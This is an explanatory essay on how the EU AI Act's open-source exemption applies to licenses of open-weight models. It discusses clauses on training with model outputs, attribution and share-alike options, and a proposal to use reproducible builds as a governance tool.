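The European Union's AI Act gives open models a legal advantage. Most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and supply information to companies that build on the model. Providers outside the Union must also appoint a representative there. The Act lifts these duties for a model under a free and open-source license if its weights and information about its architecture and use are public. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models that pose a systemic risk get no exemption,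 and the Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a license qualifies only if it lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission says the license should allow use "without any restrictions besides restrictions ensuring attribution" or distribution under the same or comparable terms.

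Generating answers to train another model is a way of using the first one, so a clause that forbids it restricts use. The clause also serves neither attribution nor share-alike. A model whose license contains a ban like Llama 2's would therefore probably lose its exemption. A developer's objection that the ban concerns the answers and not the model would be weak, because the user agrees to the ban in order to use the model.

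Attribution and share-alike clauses are much safer because the guidelines expressly allow both. However, it is unclear whether a student model trained only on outputs counts as one of the "derivatives" that the guidelines mention. If it doesn't, the guidelines might not permit a share-alike clause that dictates the student's license.

RAIL's thirteen forbidden uses would fail the same test if the Commission applied it strictly. The Commission might be more lenient toward a narrow safety rule than toward a commercial one. It already accepts reasonable safety measures for obtaining a model, such as identity checks, if they don't discriminate unfairly.

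A RAIL license on the teacher model could also disqualify the student model from the exemption. The student's developer may want to use the MIT license, but the teacher's license requires the student to carry the same thirteen restrictions. If those restrictions disqualify the teacher, they disqualify the student too, even if its developer publishes everything else.

How much the exemption matters depends on the developer. A large company can afford some documentation and a representative in Europe, and its biggest models may pose a systemic risk and so not qualify anyway. A small laboratory outside Europe would save more. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces these duties with fines from 2 August 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

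### Five choices for an open model's license

A developer who publishes weights can leave outputs out of the license, expressly permit training on them, ask for credit, require models trained on them to carry the same license, or forbid training on them. The table compares these choices, and its last column is based on the reading of the guidelines above.

| Choice | Ordinary users | Competitors | Safety | European exemption |
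|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Free to use the answers | May train on them, though a cautious lawyer may hesitate | No restriction reaches the student | Kept |
| Express permission | The same | May train on them without doubt | The same | Kept |
| Attribution | No change unless they release a student | May train, but must name the teacher | Easier to trace a flaw back to the teacher | Probably kept |
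| Share-alike | No change unless they release a student | May train, but can't release the student on proprietary terms | Passes on any safety terms in the license | Probably kept |
| Ban on training | Can't train even a small model for themselves | Must find another teacher or ignore the ban | Stops some students, but not altered copies of the teacher | Probably lost |

The main advantage of a license that explicitly permits use of a model's output, over one that doesn't mention output, is that it reassures people. The developer seldom has a claim to the output anyway, but after bans on some uses of output, like Llama 2's, a company's lawyers may look for a sentence on the subject. One line of permission would answer their question, much as the GNU Project's gperf manual does for users of that program. OpenMDW, a permissive license written for models, sets no conditions on output.

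Chae and colleagues prefer attribution. They rewrote the Apache License for models, and their draft permits training on a model's outputs if the new model's name begins with the original model's name. This is a general form of Meta's naming rule, and it works badly once several developers adopt it, because a model trained on the outputs of two others can't have a name that begins with both of theirs. Credit in the new model's documentation would avoid this problem. The same researchers have designed a form for it, where developers state which models supplied training examples, answers or feedback, and what share of the data came from them.

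Such a record would be useful for safety. If researchers found that a teacher model gave dangerous advice about mixing medicines, they could look up its student models and warn their developers. Attribution is also a small burden for competitors, so they may comply even if no court would make them.

A share-alike clause requires much more. It would keep a company from releasing a student model under a proprietary license if the student was trained on an open model's answers. It also has the problems of extending copyleft through training, and a student trained on the answers of two models with different share-alike licenses might have no license under which it could lawfully be released. The clause can pass on only the safety terms already in the license. An ordinary copyleft license would keep the student's weights available for researchers to inspect, but would let anyone use them for any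 purpose.

The safety case for banning distillation is weakest when the model is open. The provider of a hosted model can argue that distillation gives people the model's abilities without its safeguards. But someone who wants an open-weight model without its safeguards can fine-tune the weights instead of distilling it. So the ban mostly affects developers who want a smaller or cheaper model and who read and follow the license. They can easily choose another teacher model, as programmers once chose other parser generators over Bison.

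For most open-weight developers, it seems best to expressly permit use of the model's output and ask for credit. Developers worried about misuse can still restrict particular uses of the model, but some descendant models will probably be released without those terms.

### Reproducible builds instead of share-alike

Hatta thinks license terms are the wrong tool for governing open models. Copyleft worked, in Hatta's account, because source code and the finished program have a fixed relationship, so anyone with the source could in principle rebuild the program and see what it did. A model's weights depend on the code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn in training and even the type of processor, so having one or two of these isn't enough to do the same with a model. AI has also made copylefted code easy to rewrite, as the chardet dispute suggested.

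The proposed replacement is the reproducible build, in which anyone who starts from the same declared inputs gets an identical result, bit for bit. Some free software projects, including Debian, already use this method to check that nobody has tampered with a program. Hatta sets out seven requirements for advanced AI:

1. The developer lists every input, including the exact training data.
2. Training gives the same result each time, or stays within a stated tolerance.
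3. The developer specifies the software tools and hardware.
4. Independent organizations repeat the work and publish their results.
5. A system that modifies itself keeps a signed log of every change.
6. Its modified versions remain reproducible. Hatta calls this a research target, because no existing design is known to achieve it.
7. The cost stays realistic for the size of the model.

Part of this is already possible. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, got identical answers from the model Qwen3-8B in 1,000 runs, though this reduced its speed by about 61.5 percent. Another team later cut the slowdown to about 34 percent. Both results are for running a model, and repeating its training is much more expensive. Hatta accepts that full reproducibility is not a meaningful demand for a model with a trillion weights at 2026 prices, and would start with small models and spot checks.

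In distillation, the proposal could show where a student model's abilities came from, which license clauses can't do. The student's list of inputs would include the teacher's 100,000 answers. If the teacher were an open-weight model that gave repeatable answers, a third party could rerun some of the questions and check that the answers came from it.

But reproducibility doesn't give anyone a reason to publish the list. Copyleft could be enforced through copyright, but a company that trained secretly on a rival's answers would not offer a reproducible build. Publishing the exact data would also often infringe other people's copyrights, a problem also raised by the Free Software Foundation's request to Anthropic. Hatta suggests that governments could require the first four items for systems used in public procurement, defense and safety-critical medicine. Companies would then have to comply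 to sell in those markets, much as copyright made developers comply with the GPL.

Hatta doesn't abandon share-alike entirely. When an advanced system generates data to improve itself, the paper tentatively suggests an obligation to release the data on terms that keep later versions reproducible. That would still be a condition on output, and whoever imposed it would need a contract, a copyright or a law to enforce it.
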